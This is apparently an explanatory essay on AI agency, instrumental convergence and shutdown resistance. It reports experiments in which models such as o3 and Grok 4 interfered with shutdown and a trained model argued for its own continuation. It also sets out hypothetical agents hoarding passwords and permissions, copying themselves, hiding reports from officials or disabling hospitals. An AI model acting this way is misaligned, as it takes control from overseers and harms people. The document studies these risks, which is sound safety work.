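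On average, 97 percent of the model's moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79 percent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not just relying on a habit such as heading right. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every attempt. But when the researchers removed the door and left the useless key, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of attempts, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in the prompt.

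The researchers trained probes, which are small networks that read the model's internal activity and predict what information it contains. One set of probes predicted what was in each square of the grid. The best type got about 70 percent of squares right, while a simpler type got 39 percent on the grid size where the better one did best. The probes marked the goal's true square between 83 and 99 percent of the time, but they often marked neighbouring squares as well, and they missed many walls. The model seemed to have an imprecise map that kept roughly the information it needed.

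The researchers then checked the model's moves against the decoded map. On average, 82.5 percent of the moves were optimal according to the map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58 percent were right on the map, which suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate internal map rather than weak pursuit of the goal. This is only suggestive, because two of the four directions are often equally good and some matches would occur by chance. About 87 percent of the moves were optimal on the real grid, slightly more than on the decoded map. The researchers think this may be because they reduced each uncertain position to a single square. When they allowed several likely squares, more moves were optimal on the decoded maps than on the real grid, but this also gives each move more chances to count as right.

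Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right 41.5 percent of the time before the model had reasoned about its move and 66.5 percent afterwards, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Before reasoning, it got the first five moves all right 7.3 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for random guessing. Reasoning made the next few moves easier to read but the longer plan and the map harder. Bigger probes did not consistently do better, which is evidence against the probe solving the maze by itself. Beating random guessing is only weak evidence of a plan, though, because paths often continue in the same direction, and a probe could learn that without finding any plan.

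The most important limit is that the model contained the information but may not have been using it in the form that the probes found. The researchers replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. If the model was using what the probes had read, its moves should have changed. They changed only when the researchers replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Replacing it in a single layer, at the points where the probes had read the map, did not change the moves.

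The study is also better evidence of where the model represents the goal square as being than of why the model goes there. A model told to avoid that square would presumably encode its location too. The setting was simple, with the whole grid visible and the goal stated in the prompt. When the researchers hid parts of the grid, GPT-OSS-20B did badly, and even the much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking kept heading into known dead ends.

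### Changing the goal to see what happens

A probe can find information that a system never uses, so a stronger test changes the information to see whether the system's behaviour changes too. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes intervention-based tests to distinguish systems that only appear to have a goal from those with a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about one. It argues that this distinction affects safety because it shows when it makes sense to call a system an agent and who should be responsible for what the system does.

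An engineer could test whether the hospital delivery robot stores its destination in a particular place by changing what is stored there from the pharmacy to the kitchen. If the robot then went to the kitchen from any starting point and found a way round a closed corridor, the stored information would be guiding its choices. If it made one odd turn and carried on to the pharmacy, the engineer would have changed something less important. A test of stabilisation would check whether the robot later restored the pharmacy as its destination. A robot that did so would be harder to correct.

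Searching a real network for a represented goal may not give a clear result. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes an attempt to find and redirect the goals of a small agent trained by reward. The researcher did not find a general ability to reason towards goals, but did find "goal-specific reflexes" that interventions could partly redirect. An agent made up of these reflexes might pursue its usual goals well and still have no single place where an engineer could substitute a new one.

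### A profile of agency

If a system can represent a goal in one way but not in another, a single threshold for agency would hide much of how systems differ. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung proposes five dimensions along which their agency can vary. None requires consciousness by definition, although Dung leaves open whether some kinds of agency need it in practice.

| Dimension | Low level | High level | Bearing on catastrophic risk |
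|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeks certain states despite disturbances | Chooses actions by the value of their expected outcomes | Without it, a system would not seek power systematically |
| Autonomy | Starts its own activity | Relies on learning more than on built-in knowledge | A system that waits for prompts can't keep up a conflict with people |
| Efficacy | Acts with human supervision and help | Changes the physical world without help | People can stop helping a system that depends on them |
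| Planning | Learns that some steps pay off only later | Carries out coherent plans over long periods | Disempowering people would probably take many steps |
| Intentionality | Has belief-like states that it updates | Reflects on its reasons and accepts or rejects them | Unclear, because reflection could make a system more or less dangerous |

Dung uses Dennett's account for the low level of goal-directedness, but requires the high level to have separate representations of how good an outcome is and of which actions lead to it. Psychologists test for this in animals by changing the value of an outcome. For example, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and then experimenters make that food sickening. The rat soon presses less often if its choice depends on the food's value, but carries on for a while if pressing has become a habit. Experiments like this can reveal something about a system's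 internal organisation from its behaviour alone.

A profile can also show how a system's risk changes when only part of the system changes. On Dung's account, a language model that answers questions has little autonomy or efficacy because it waits for a prompt and produces only text. The same model running as an AI agent with access to a company's servers scores higher on both, even if its internal representations are unchanged. Dung warns that low scores do not rule out catastrophe, since people could use the system to harm others, or the system could deceive people into acting for it.

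*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) likewise describes agency as a profile of seven capacities, including representation, learning and planning. It places a sponge larva and a robotic vacuum cleaner near the bottom. Such profiles avoid the averaging that weakened the Functional Intentionality Test. But like that test, they have no separate score for what the goal is or whether the system accepts correction.

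### Goals that nobody can find

Carlsmith distinguishes "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness. Roughly, a clean system has a definite goal that its planning serves, while a messy one has many habits and rules of thumb that together push it towards an outcome. Human ambition is often messy. Someone may climb to the top of a company through vanity, habit and a dislike of being told what to do, without ever planning to get there. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt internal probes for a related reason, that researchers using them must assume goals are distinct enough to list and search for one by one.

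An AI agent might learn to ask for wider permissions whenever something blocks it, save every password it comes across, and start another copy of itself when a job is running late. It could end up in control of a company's network even though no part of it represents that outcome. An agent may also keep part of its goal in notes that it rereads and rewrites, or take over the goals of other agents it works with, so a probe that finds the goal one day may find nothing a few days later.

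Researchers can partly adapt by reading the notes and probing for both final goals and dangerous steps, such as a plan to get round a refusal. Finding a plan to disable the company's backups is a good reason to switch the agent off. If they find nothing, the agent may be harmless, or its goal may be spread across habits that each look harmless.

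## The view that resource seeking is what makes goals dangerous

People may be able to predict some of what an AI agent will do even if nobody can identify its goal. A wedding planner and a cancer researcher want very different things, but both could use more money. On this view, the danger comes from resource seeking, which means acquiring access, money, computing power, information or allies that would serve many ends. People need many of the same resources, and an agent that held enough of them could overrule everyone else.

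### The same means for different ends

Stephen Omohundro made the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a chess-playing robot. *The Veto Variable* quotes his warning that, unless its designers took special care, the robot would try to break into other machines, copy itself and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody would have programmed it to do these things, but a robot that aims only to win has a reason to get more computing power, which lets it examine more moves. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives" and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

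In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalized this into the instrumental convergence thesis. Some things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates are survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and resources. He imagines one agent that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and another that wants only to calculate digits of pi. More computers would help both. If Bostrom is right, a machine could still be dangerous even if its goal sounds harmless.

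The argument doesn't require the agent to feel anything. Bostrom avoided Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He pointed out that people have no drive to fill in a tax return, but they do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with most of their other goals. An AI agent could likewise seek money just because its planning shows that money would help it reach its goals.

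### A fork with four endings

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave the idea its best-known mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They represent a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to every state of the agent's environment, and ask which actions are best for most reward functions.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it reaches an end state and stays there for good. If it goes right, it reaches a junction, where it can choose one of three other end states to stay in. We don't know the agent's goal, so we draw the reward for each state independently from the same distribution. An agent that cares only about the long run will head for the end state with the highest reward. Each of the four is equally likely to be the best, so going right is best for three quarters of the possible goals.

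Another way to get this answer is to fix four rewards, say 9, 6, 4 and 1, and count the 24 ways of assigning them to the end states. The 9 is on the right in 18 of them, which is three quarters again. Any four different numbers would give the same result. This is close to what Turner and colleagues mean by "most". They prove that if one action leaves open a copy of everything another action leaves open, then for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second.

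The result depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Let γ be the weight that it gives each step relative to the step before, so that γ = 0 means it cares only about the very next state and γ close to 1 means it cares about the distant future. Call the reward on the left *S*, the reward at the junction *J*, and the highest of the three rewards beyond it *M*. Going right is better when

$$(1-\gamma)J+\gamma M>S$$

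If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that *S* falls below any number in that range is the number itself. The share of goals that favour going right is therefore the average of the left-hand side. The average of *J* is ½ and the average of the best of three draws is ¾, so

$$\text{share favouring right}=(1-\gamma)\cdot\tfrac12+\gamma\cdot\tfrac34=\tfrac12+\tfrac{\gamma}{4}$$

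An agent that looks only one step ahead is as likely to go left as right. With γ at 0.2, 55 percent of goals favour going right, and the figure approaches 75 percent as the agent becomes more patient.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over possible reward functions and excluding the reward for the state itself. With evenly spread rewards, the junction has a power of ¾ and the end state on the left ½. But the action that leads to the state with more power isn't always the best one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of ¾ and another to a state with a power of ⅔, yet the second action is best for two thirds of goals. Similarly, a large railway station offers more destinations than a small one, but most passengers may still have a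 shorter trip through the small one.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem applies to an agent that always acts optimally in an environment with a finite number of states and can see which state it is in. Real AI agents act on partial information and make mistakes. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over, but they did not prove it. They also conjectured but did not prove that such agents accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and said that nobody yet understood formally when power-seeking tends to disempower others.

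The count also depends on treating every arrangement of rewards as equally relevant. If the three end states on the right were rooms that differed only in the colour of their wallpaper, few agents would care which one they reached. The three rooms would then have almost the same reward, and the share of goals favouring right would fall to about half. Thorstad takes this objection further by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can only count sheep in various ways. If Dreamland offered a hundred end states at the fork, against three on the other side, about 97 percent of randomly assigned goals would favour it. Either adding Dreamland is an absurdly easy solution to the problem of power-seeking, or a clever agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike. Thorstad finds the second answer more plausible, but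 then counting states is not a reliable way to work out what an agent would do.

Thorstad also questions whether the rearrangements are relevant to any actual agent. Someone who could help an old lady across the street or rob her might value these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the values describes someone who would rather rob her, and adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime. But the existence of these rearrangements doesn't make a decent person any more likely to commit a crime. Turner and colleagues partly agree, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad forms of power-seeking.

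The theorem shows that a bias towards keeping options open can come from the structure of the environment. It is most useful as an answer to people who think that worries about power-seeking come only from imagining machines as ambitious humans. The figure of three quarters is not an estimate of how many AI systems will seek power.

### Useful to have, worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that Bostrom infers what an agent will probably pursue from what would be useful to it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because the wealth isn't worth the time it would take. He also answers the objection that a superintelligence could get rich with little sacrifice. He says that what counts as a sacrifice depends on what the agent wants, so the objection assumes something about desires that Bostrom says we can't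 predict.

Gallow then asks what a perfectly rational superintelligence, which he calls Sia, would choose if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. For any two actions with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires would lead Sia to prefer the first and infinitely many would lead it to prefer the second, so the question has to be how probable each choice is. If Sia has *n* actions to choose from, an action only needs a probability above 1/*n* to count as favoured, even if Sia will probably do something else.

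Three biases pass this test. One is towards actions that leave less to chance. Suppose two of Sia's options each lead to a known outcome, while a third tosses a coin to decide between two further outcomes. If the value of each outcome is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the value of the coin toss is an average of two such numbers, so it tends to fall near the middle. The coin toss is the best option for about 29 percent of random desires, against 35 percent for each of the others. Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires, as Bostrom expected, and another towards actions that allow more choices later.

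Gallow does not find a bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. Having more choices later can overlap with having power, but the two are different. Thorstad reports Gallow's point that disempowering humanity could even reduce options, because there would be fewer agents left to interact with. The biases can also conflict. Gallow explained to a commenter that more plans pass through an action that opens up choices, which favours it, but those plans also leave more to chance, which counts against it. He had no idea which bias would be stronger in the commenter's case.

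Gallow concludes that these biases support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly. This conclusion depends heavily on his assumption that we can't infer how much Sia values one possible world from how much it values another. But real goals usually give similar worlds similar values. An agent that wants more paperclips prefers a world with a million to one with a thousand, and a billion to either, and this regularity is part of what makes resources useful to it. Gallow accepts that his way of assigning probabilities to desires is the place to object, but asks critics which alternative they would use. That is a fair challenge, since answering it requires a claim about what real AI systems want.

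Thorstad thinks the standard risk argument requires more than AI systems being likely to pursue power. Most people pursue money to some extent, but far fewer would rob a bank, even if they could get away with it, because they also care about others and about the law. Almost nobody tries to take permanent control of humanity, which is the degree of power seeking the argument depends on. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar comparison with nation-states, which seek power but do not always destroy their competitors, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere.

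Whether AI agents have such scruples is partly an empirical question. Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every human tumours to test treatments. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, and it refused on moral grounds. This suggests that a language model would not misunderstand the instruction as Russell feared. It is weaker evidence of what an AI agent would do, because a system can describe the right action when asked and still take a different one during a long task.

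### When power is a predictable aim

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to Gallow and Thorstad. He thinks the idea that power serves most goals contains an important truth, and he looks for assumptions under which he can prove it.

Tarsney's agents maximise expected utility. He assumes that someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals would consider every swap of utilities between outcomes equally likely, rule out no possible goal, and expect the agent to care about something. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the values of different outcomes are independent.

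Tarsney defines power as the ability to influence how likely various outcomes are. An agent has more power in a position where it can bring about a wider range of probabilities, but "wider" can mean several things. He compares a stronger and a weaker position in four ways and works out which one an agent with random goals would choose.

| What the stronger position allows | What an agent with random goals does |
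|---|---|
| Everything the weaker one allows, and more | Is more likely to choose it, but not certain to |
| An improvement on the weaker one whatever the agent's goal | Chooses it with probability 1 |
| Everything the weaker one allows, and more, after some outcomes trade places | Is at least as likely to choose it, and sometimes only equally likely |
| An improvement whatever the agent's goal, after some outcomes trade places | Is more likely to choose it, but not certain to |

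The third row is the least intuitive. Suppose one path leads to a lottery that favours tea over coffee, and the other to a choice between two lotteries that both favour coffee. The second path offers more choice, but an agent that prefers tea will still take the first, so an agent with random tastes is equally likely to take either path.

The second row comes closest to Omohundro's claim about resources. If more money or computing power would improve an agent's chances of getting what it wants, whatever that is, the agent will choose to have more, even at some small risk. Tarsney admits that this involves a good deal of idealisation, because real choices nearly always rule out some options.

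He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what these agents will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any single outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any single outcome to one half and leave the others at one sixth each. An agent that finds only one outcome bad prefers the first position, where it is certain to avoid that outcome. If it instead finds only one outcome good, it prefers the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is one half rather than one third. Which position is more powerful therefore depends on how many of the outcomes the agent finds good.

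The prediction becomes much stronger when an agent could gain absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would do at least as well as in any other position, whatever its goal, and nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that most of his agents would find such power tempting unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to seek it. If future AI agents instead live in a world like ours, where even the most powerful cannot expect to come close to total control and the attempt is risky, he thinks the usefulness of power may help us little in predicting what they will do.

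This condition counts against the most comforting reading of Gallow and Thorstad, because the agents whose behaviour is easiest to predict from the usefulness of power are the ones with the best chance of taking over. But Tarsney does not argue that AI systems will have random or nearly random goals. He leaves open that their values might make them uninterested in power, or make their power harmless.

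### Is the concept too vague to use?

In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) objects that people have used the term "instrumental convergence" too loosely for it to have made any meaningful prediction, and suspects that no definition can fix this. Arepo disclaims expertise and describes the essay, posted on the forum LessWrong in October, as a work in progress. Arepo thinks that on the most charitable reading the idea predicts AI behaviour less well than a good general model should, and adds that sweeping predictions made before any evidence have a poor record in other fields. Many people who work on AI safety still rely on the idea, including when they discuss an attack in which an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Arepo wants a more grounded framework to replace it, and warns that stories about AI takeover may encourage warlike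 and nationalistic feeling.

Critics are right that informal claims about most goals giving an agent reason to seek resources are often vague. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and anyone who says that money promotes most goals should be able to say what that means. But calling the idea incoherent goes too far. Turner et al. and Tarsney give definitions precise enough to prove results, though those results are narrower than the informal claim.

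The concept of instrumental convergence can also help people recognize that something was built for a purpose, without having to predict a takeover. In *Instrumental Convergence*, Yudkowsky (2025) imagines explorers who land on a distant planet and find giant metal pipes crossed by superconducting cables that carry high-voltage currents. He argues that even though the explorers don't know what the structure is for, they can infer that somebody built it for a purpose, because many different purposes would lead a builder to use cables like these. Inferring from the means that some goal exists is easier than predicting the means from an unknown goal.

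Safety engineers can reason the same way. If an AI agent asked to tidy a spreadsheet starts collecting passwords, they can see that something is wrong without knowing what it is trying to do. They would still need to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as a faulty script that copies every file it finds.

### Seeking power with no chance of success

Tarsney's agents seek power when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. In *Misguided power-seeking*, Taylor (2026) argues that real models may seek power even when the benefits don't outweigh the drawbacks. Taylor says this tendency could arise because a model takes on a power-hungry character, or because reinforcement learning (training by reward) gives it a desire for power that no longer serves any further goal.

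Thorstad describes a small experiment in which something useful became an end in itself. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value the keys as well. When there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. An AI agent that had often succeeded by getting wider permissions could similarly learn to collect permissions.

Taylor combines this with the unevenness of AI abilities. Models are very good at tasks with a clear check for success, such as breaking into a computer, but they may be poor at judging whether a break-in helps a larger plan. A model could therefore carry out a dangerous step perfectly as part of a plan to seize power that had no plausible chance of working. For example, an agent might shut down a regional hospital network because it had decided that this was the first step to controlling the country, and the hospitals would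 be down even though the plan failed.

Taylor expects this danger to arrive before the danger from rational power-seeking, and recommends limiting what models can do. The argument rests on scenarios, so it shows that the danger is possible but not how likely it is. It does expose a gap in the reassuring arguments from Gallow and Tarsney, which are about perfectly rational agents. Those agents would not attempt a takeover that demanded too much or was unlikely to succeed, but a model that misjudges the odds or seeks power for its own sake might.

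### Scope, horizon and openness to correction

If an agent seeks power only as a means, how much power it seeks depends largely on its goal. One of Gallow's examples is an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It has no reason to hoard money or invent new technology, because that would delay the milk. If its goal were instead to make sure that no household in the country ever ran out of milk, it could use farms, lorries, money and influence over trade policy, and there would always be some small risk of a shortage left to remove. The second agent would be more dangerous even if both had the same skills and access.

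The new goal has a wider scope, covering a whole country instead of one errand. The agent also has no point at which it can stop. An agent that would settle for a well-stocked shop, by contrast, might already expect to do well enough without more power, which is one of Tarsney's exceptions.

The second goal also has a longer horizon. Bostrom's argument that survival is useful assumes a goal that "extends some way into the future", and the fork gave a numerical example of the same dependence. An agent with a short horizon has less reason to accumulate things that pay off later, but it could still harm people. For example, an agent in a great hurry to get milk might take the nearest car and drive it through a crowd.

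Openness to correction matters because an agent that treats its goal as settled has a reason to weaken anyone who could change it. *The Veto Variable* explicitly limits its argument to agents that see human intervention only as a threat to the goal, never as evidence that they have misunderstood the goal or are pursuing it badly. If an agent is uncertain about its goal and has good reason to trust people's judgement, deferring to them is the better choice. An agent with a kind goal still needs this uncertainty. An agent that was sure it knew how to keep a town healthy might show the officials in charge only favourable reports, so that they never used their power to stop it. The officials would then have lost control, even though nobody's health had suffered.

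Philosophers disagree about whether rational agents must protect their goals. Bostrom argues that they have reason to, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal in the future. But he allows exceptions. For example, an agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it enough to make deals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler 2025) denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal is not failing to take the means to a goal it still has. If this is right, an agent that lets people change its goal need not be irrational, which is encouraging for anyone trying to build one. But training could still make an agent guard its goal.

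Rules weaken the argument in a different way, by restricting how an agent pursues an outcome. An agent that follows the rule "take no access without permission" won't use a password without permission, even if the password would help. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that AI systems with quite alien motivations could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. But the similar-sounding rule "make sure that nobody ever takes access without permission" describes an outcome across the whole world, and an agent might want a great deal of power to bring that about.

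Tarsney accepts that a strong enough aversion to seeking power would stop an agent from seeking it. He adds that if we know nothing about an agent, we have no more reason to expect an aversion than an attraction. Developers do know something about their agents, because they choose the training. But it is hard to check that an agent has learned a rule against seeking power before it meets a situation where breaking the rule would benefit it.

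### One resource for one task

These conditions also help to separate ordinary resource use from the dangerous kind. Suppose an AI agent runs out of disk space while converting a company's videos. It rents another disk within its budget, finishes the job and cancels the rental. It took only the storage the task required and kept it only as long as necessary. If it also saves an administrator's password that has nothing to do with the videos, that password would be useful for almost any later purpose, so counting the resources an agent acquires would miss an important difference between the two.

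Testers could tell the two patterns apart by giving the agent access to something useless for its present task but useful for most others, such as a key that opens every server. An agent that takes only what its task needs will ignore the key. Testers could also check whether the agent gives resources back when the job ends or keeps extending the job to keep them.

Testers should also record who loses control as a result. In one of Tarsney's examples, friends order a pizza together, and each is so deferential that anyone who suggested a topping would get it. Each has complete power over the pizza without having taken it from the others. When agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's gain in power is at least partly another's loss. An AI agent that learns a new programming language gains power in Tarsney's sense, but one that changes the administrators' passwords gains power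 by taking it from them.

An agent that seeks only what each task requires can still accumulate resources over time. For example, an agent that does a hundred different jobs for a company may ask for one sensible permission on each. If nobody withdraws the permissions afterwards, it ends up with access to almost everything.

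## Does danger require a drive to keep existing?

Staying switched on helps with almost any task. As Stuart Russell put it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead", a line that the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). On this instrumental view, an AI agent that resists shutdown does so only to finish its task. On the biological view, caring about one's own survival is the root of agency, and an organism's other goals grow out of it. A third explanation is that language models imitate the human writing they learn from. That writing is full of people and machines fighting to survive, so a model may continue such a story when a situation resembles one.

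If an AI agent begs an engineer not to switch it off, three explanations could fit. The agent may value its own existence, it may need another hour to finish a report, or it may be saying what a computer in a film would say at that moment.

### Staying on as a means

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that makes the instrumental view precise. Someone may press an agent's shutdown button. If the agent leaves the button alone, the chance of a press is *g*, and if it interferes, the chance falls to *f*. Let *U* be the value the agent puts on what it expects to happen if it keeps running, and *P* the value it puts on what it expects after a shutdown. For an agent that maximises expected value,

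$$\text{gain from interfering}=(g-f)(U-P)$$

Suppose an agent values finishing its task at 10 and being shut down halfway at 4, and interfering with the shutdown button cuts the chance that it will be pressed from 50 to 10 percent. Interfering then gains the agent 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. If the agent has already finished, it may value shutting down and staying on equally, in which case interfering gains it nothing. If it expects a better result from shutting down, it will try to get the button pressed. Thornley proves a more general version from six assumptions, one of which is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it tampered with the button.

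The calculation contains no wish to survive, so an agent could resist shutdown without one. But the calculation doesn't show that real agents will resist. Thorstad points out, as he does about power-seeking, that an agent may also care about what people want. His dog would rather eat whatever it has found on a walk, but drops it when he asks. An agent could likewise prefer to keep working but stop when someone tells it to.

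Boudry, writing for Human Progress, objects that no chess program resists being switched off when it is about to deliver checkmate, even though it can't win if someone unplugs it. This is weak evidence about AI agents, because a chess program's calculations cover only the board, whereas an agent that reads a company's email may learn that someone plans to replace it. Boudry's practical suggestion is better. He wants developers to give AI systems goals that apply only while they are running and are always subject to further instructions. For a system that had really learned such a goal, a shutdown would not count as a failure, but it is difficult to make sure that a system has learned it.

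### Where a drive could come from without metabolism

Training can make an AI model argue for its own continuation, even though the model doesn't have to work to avoid decay as a bacterium does. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on answers that treated its continued operation as worth preserving. In one test, the model was a help-desk assistant at a university that was moving its accounts to a new system. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, and the model recommended keeping itself available throughout the move because of what it had learned about the users' problems. A judge scored this 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, though the model neither refused the request nor deceived anyone. The researchers also tried training answers that gave only practical reasons for continuation,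 but the answers that included the model's personal stake had the strongest effect.

Those researchers set out to produce the behaviour, but ordinary training may also encourage it. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Ethan Perez and colleagues, in which models with more training on human feedback more often expressed a preference for avoiding shutdown. The models were answering questionnaires, so the result does not show that they would act to avoid shutdown.

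Natural selection is the other possible source. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that it will act on AI systems because they meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions: the systems differ from one another, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some versions spread more than others. Hendrycks imagines one company telling its AI agent never to break the law and another telling its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and rivals will copy it. Over many generations, agents that deceive people, gain power and avoid deactivation would replace the more scrupulous ones.

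Hendrycks calls such agents selfish, but means only that their behaviour spreads their own information at others' expense. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat the ant. The fluke then gets into the animal's liver. The fluke doesn't need to understand or intend any of this, and neither would a selfish AI system.

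Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but reply that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce and have often chosen docile ones. AI developers likewise choose which systems to keep, and want them to be obedient. Boudry and Friederich also think AI development is a poor example of natural selection because engineers can foresee some effects of a change, redesign a system from scratch, and borrow ideas from unrelated systems. Wild species mostly change through small inherited variations.

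Three critics of this argument, writing in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, replied that people can't understand what happens inside complex AI systems, so they will have to select them by their outward behaviour. In *What Does AI Want*, Boudry answers that dog breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding genetics. But a dog that is gentle with the breeder is usually gentle at home too, whereas an AI model may be able to tell when developers are testing it. Developers could therefore select for models that behave well mainly during tests. Hendrycks similarly argues that a product can spread by merely appearing useful.

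Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would pose a grave danger if they "went feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and takes the argument that selection could produce selfish machines more seriously than the instrumental argument, because evolution has produced selfish creatures. The two sides mainly disagree about whether competition between companies already takes control of selection away from humans. Hendrycks has the stronger case where customers reward results and can't see how an agent got them, but Boudry and Friederich do where developers can detect bad behaviour and refuse to sell the system.

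### Spreading without wanting to survive

A thing can multiply and do harm without any drive to keep existing. Viruses, for example, are inert outside a cell, but an infected cell makes copies of them and the patient falls ill.

Computer worms are programs that copy themselves from one machine to another. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released one that overloaded thousands of computers, partly because it kept copying itself onto machines it had already infected. The worm had no representation of its own survival, but deleting it from one computer did not get rid of it, because copies remained on others and could return. Boudry and Friederich regard most computer viruses as only marginal cases of natural selection, since the copies don't vary. A worm can therefore do all its damage without evolving or having a drive to survive.

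Boudry is somewhat reassured by biology, where parasites almost never wipe out their hosts and viruses often become less lethal over time. But a virus can be a catastrophe without coming close to wiping out its hosts, as smallpox was.

An AI system that could copy itself like a computer worm would be much harder to stop, whatever its reason for doing so. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews two 2025 studies of this ability. One found evidence that models could copy themselves. The other tested some of the skills involved and found that models fell short. Neither showed a model continuing to replicate without help in realistic conditions, where it would have to obtain resources and avoid detection. Because the results conflict, Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence as "speculative", the lowest grade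 on their scale. Both studies tested models from mid-2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to what the much stronger models of late 2026 can do.

### Shutdown tests and unclear instructions

The best-known shutdown experiments come from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports the results of Palisade's first trials. OpenAI's o3 model interfered with its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when explicitly told to allow it. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied in the same conditions.

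Palisade's Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues published a larger study in 2026, which Thorstad examines in detail. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer later problems anyway. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

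When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 percent when they made clear that it should shut down even if this interrupted its task, and to 2 percent when they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Thorstad is cautious about these results. No model's work in the experiment could have caused serious harm, the study used only one kind of task, and most of the resistance that remained when models were told to comply came from a single model. The high rates of resistance without that instruction are also unsurprising, since the models had a task to finish and no reason to think a shutdown would do more than interrupt it.

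Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested whether unclear instructions could explain the behaviour. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025), they ran a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs in each condition. Their measure was stricter than Palisade's, because the model complied only if it asked for the next problem immediately. Trying to hand in its answers early counted as a failure.

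| What the model was told, or when the shutdown came | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| A shutdown during the task, with no advance instruction | 7% |
| The same, with an advance instruction to allow it | 84% |
| The same, with a clear statement that shutdown comes before the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same clear statement, plus news that a newer model would replace it and it would be wiped | 100% |
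| A shutdown after the task, with the original instructions | 100% |

With the clearer instructions, o3 and the smaller o4-mini also complied in every run, 500 for each model. These results fit the calculation about the shutdown button. A clear priority makes stopping worth more to the model than continuing, and finishing the task removes the reason to continue. A strong drive to survive should have appeared when the model learned that it would be wiped, but none did.

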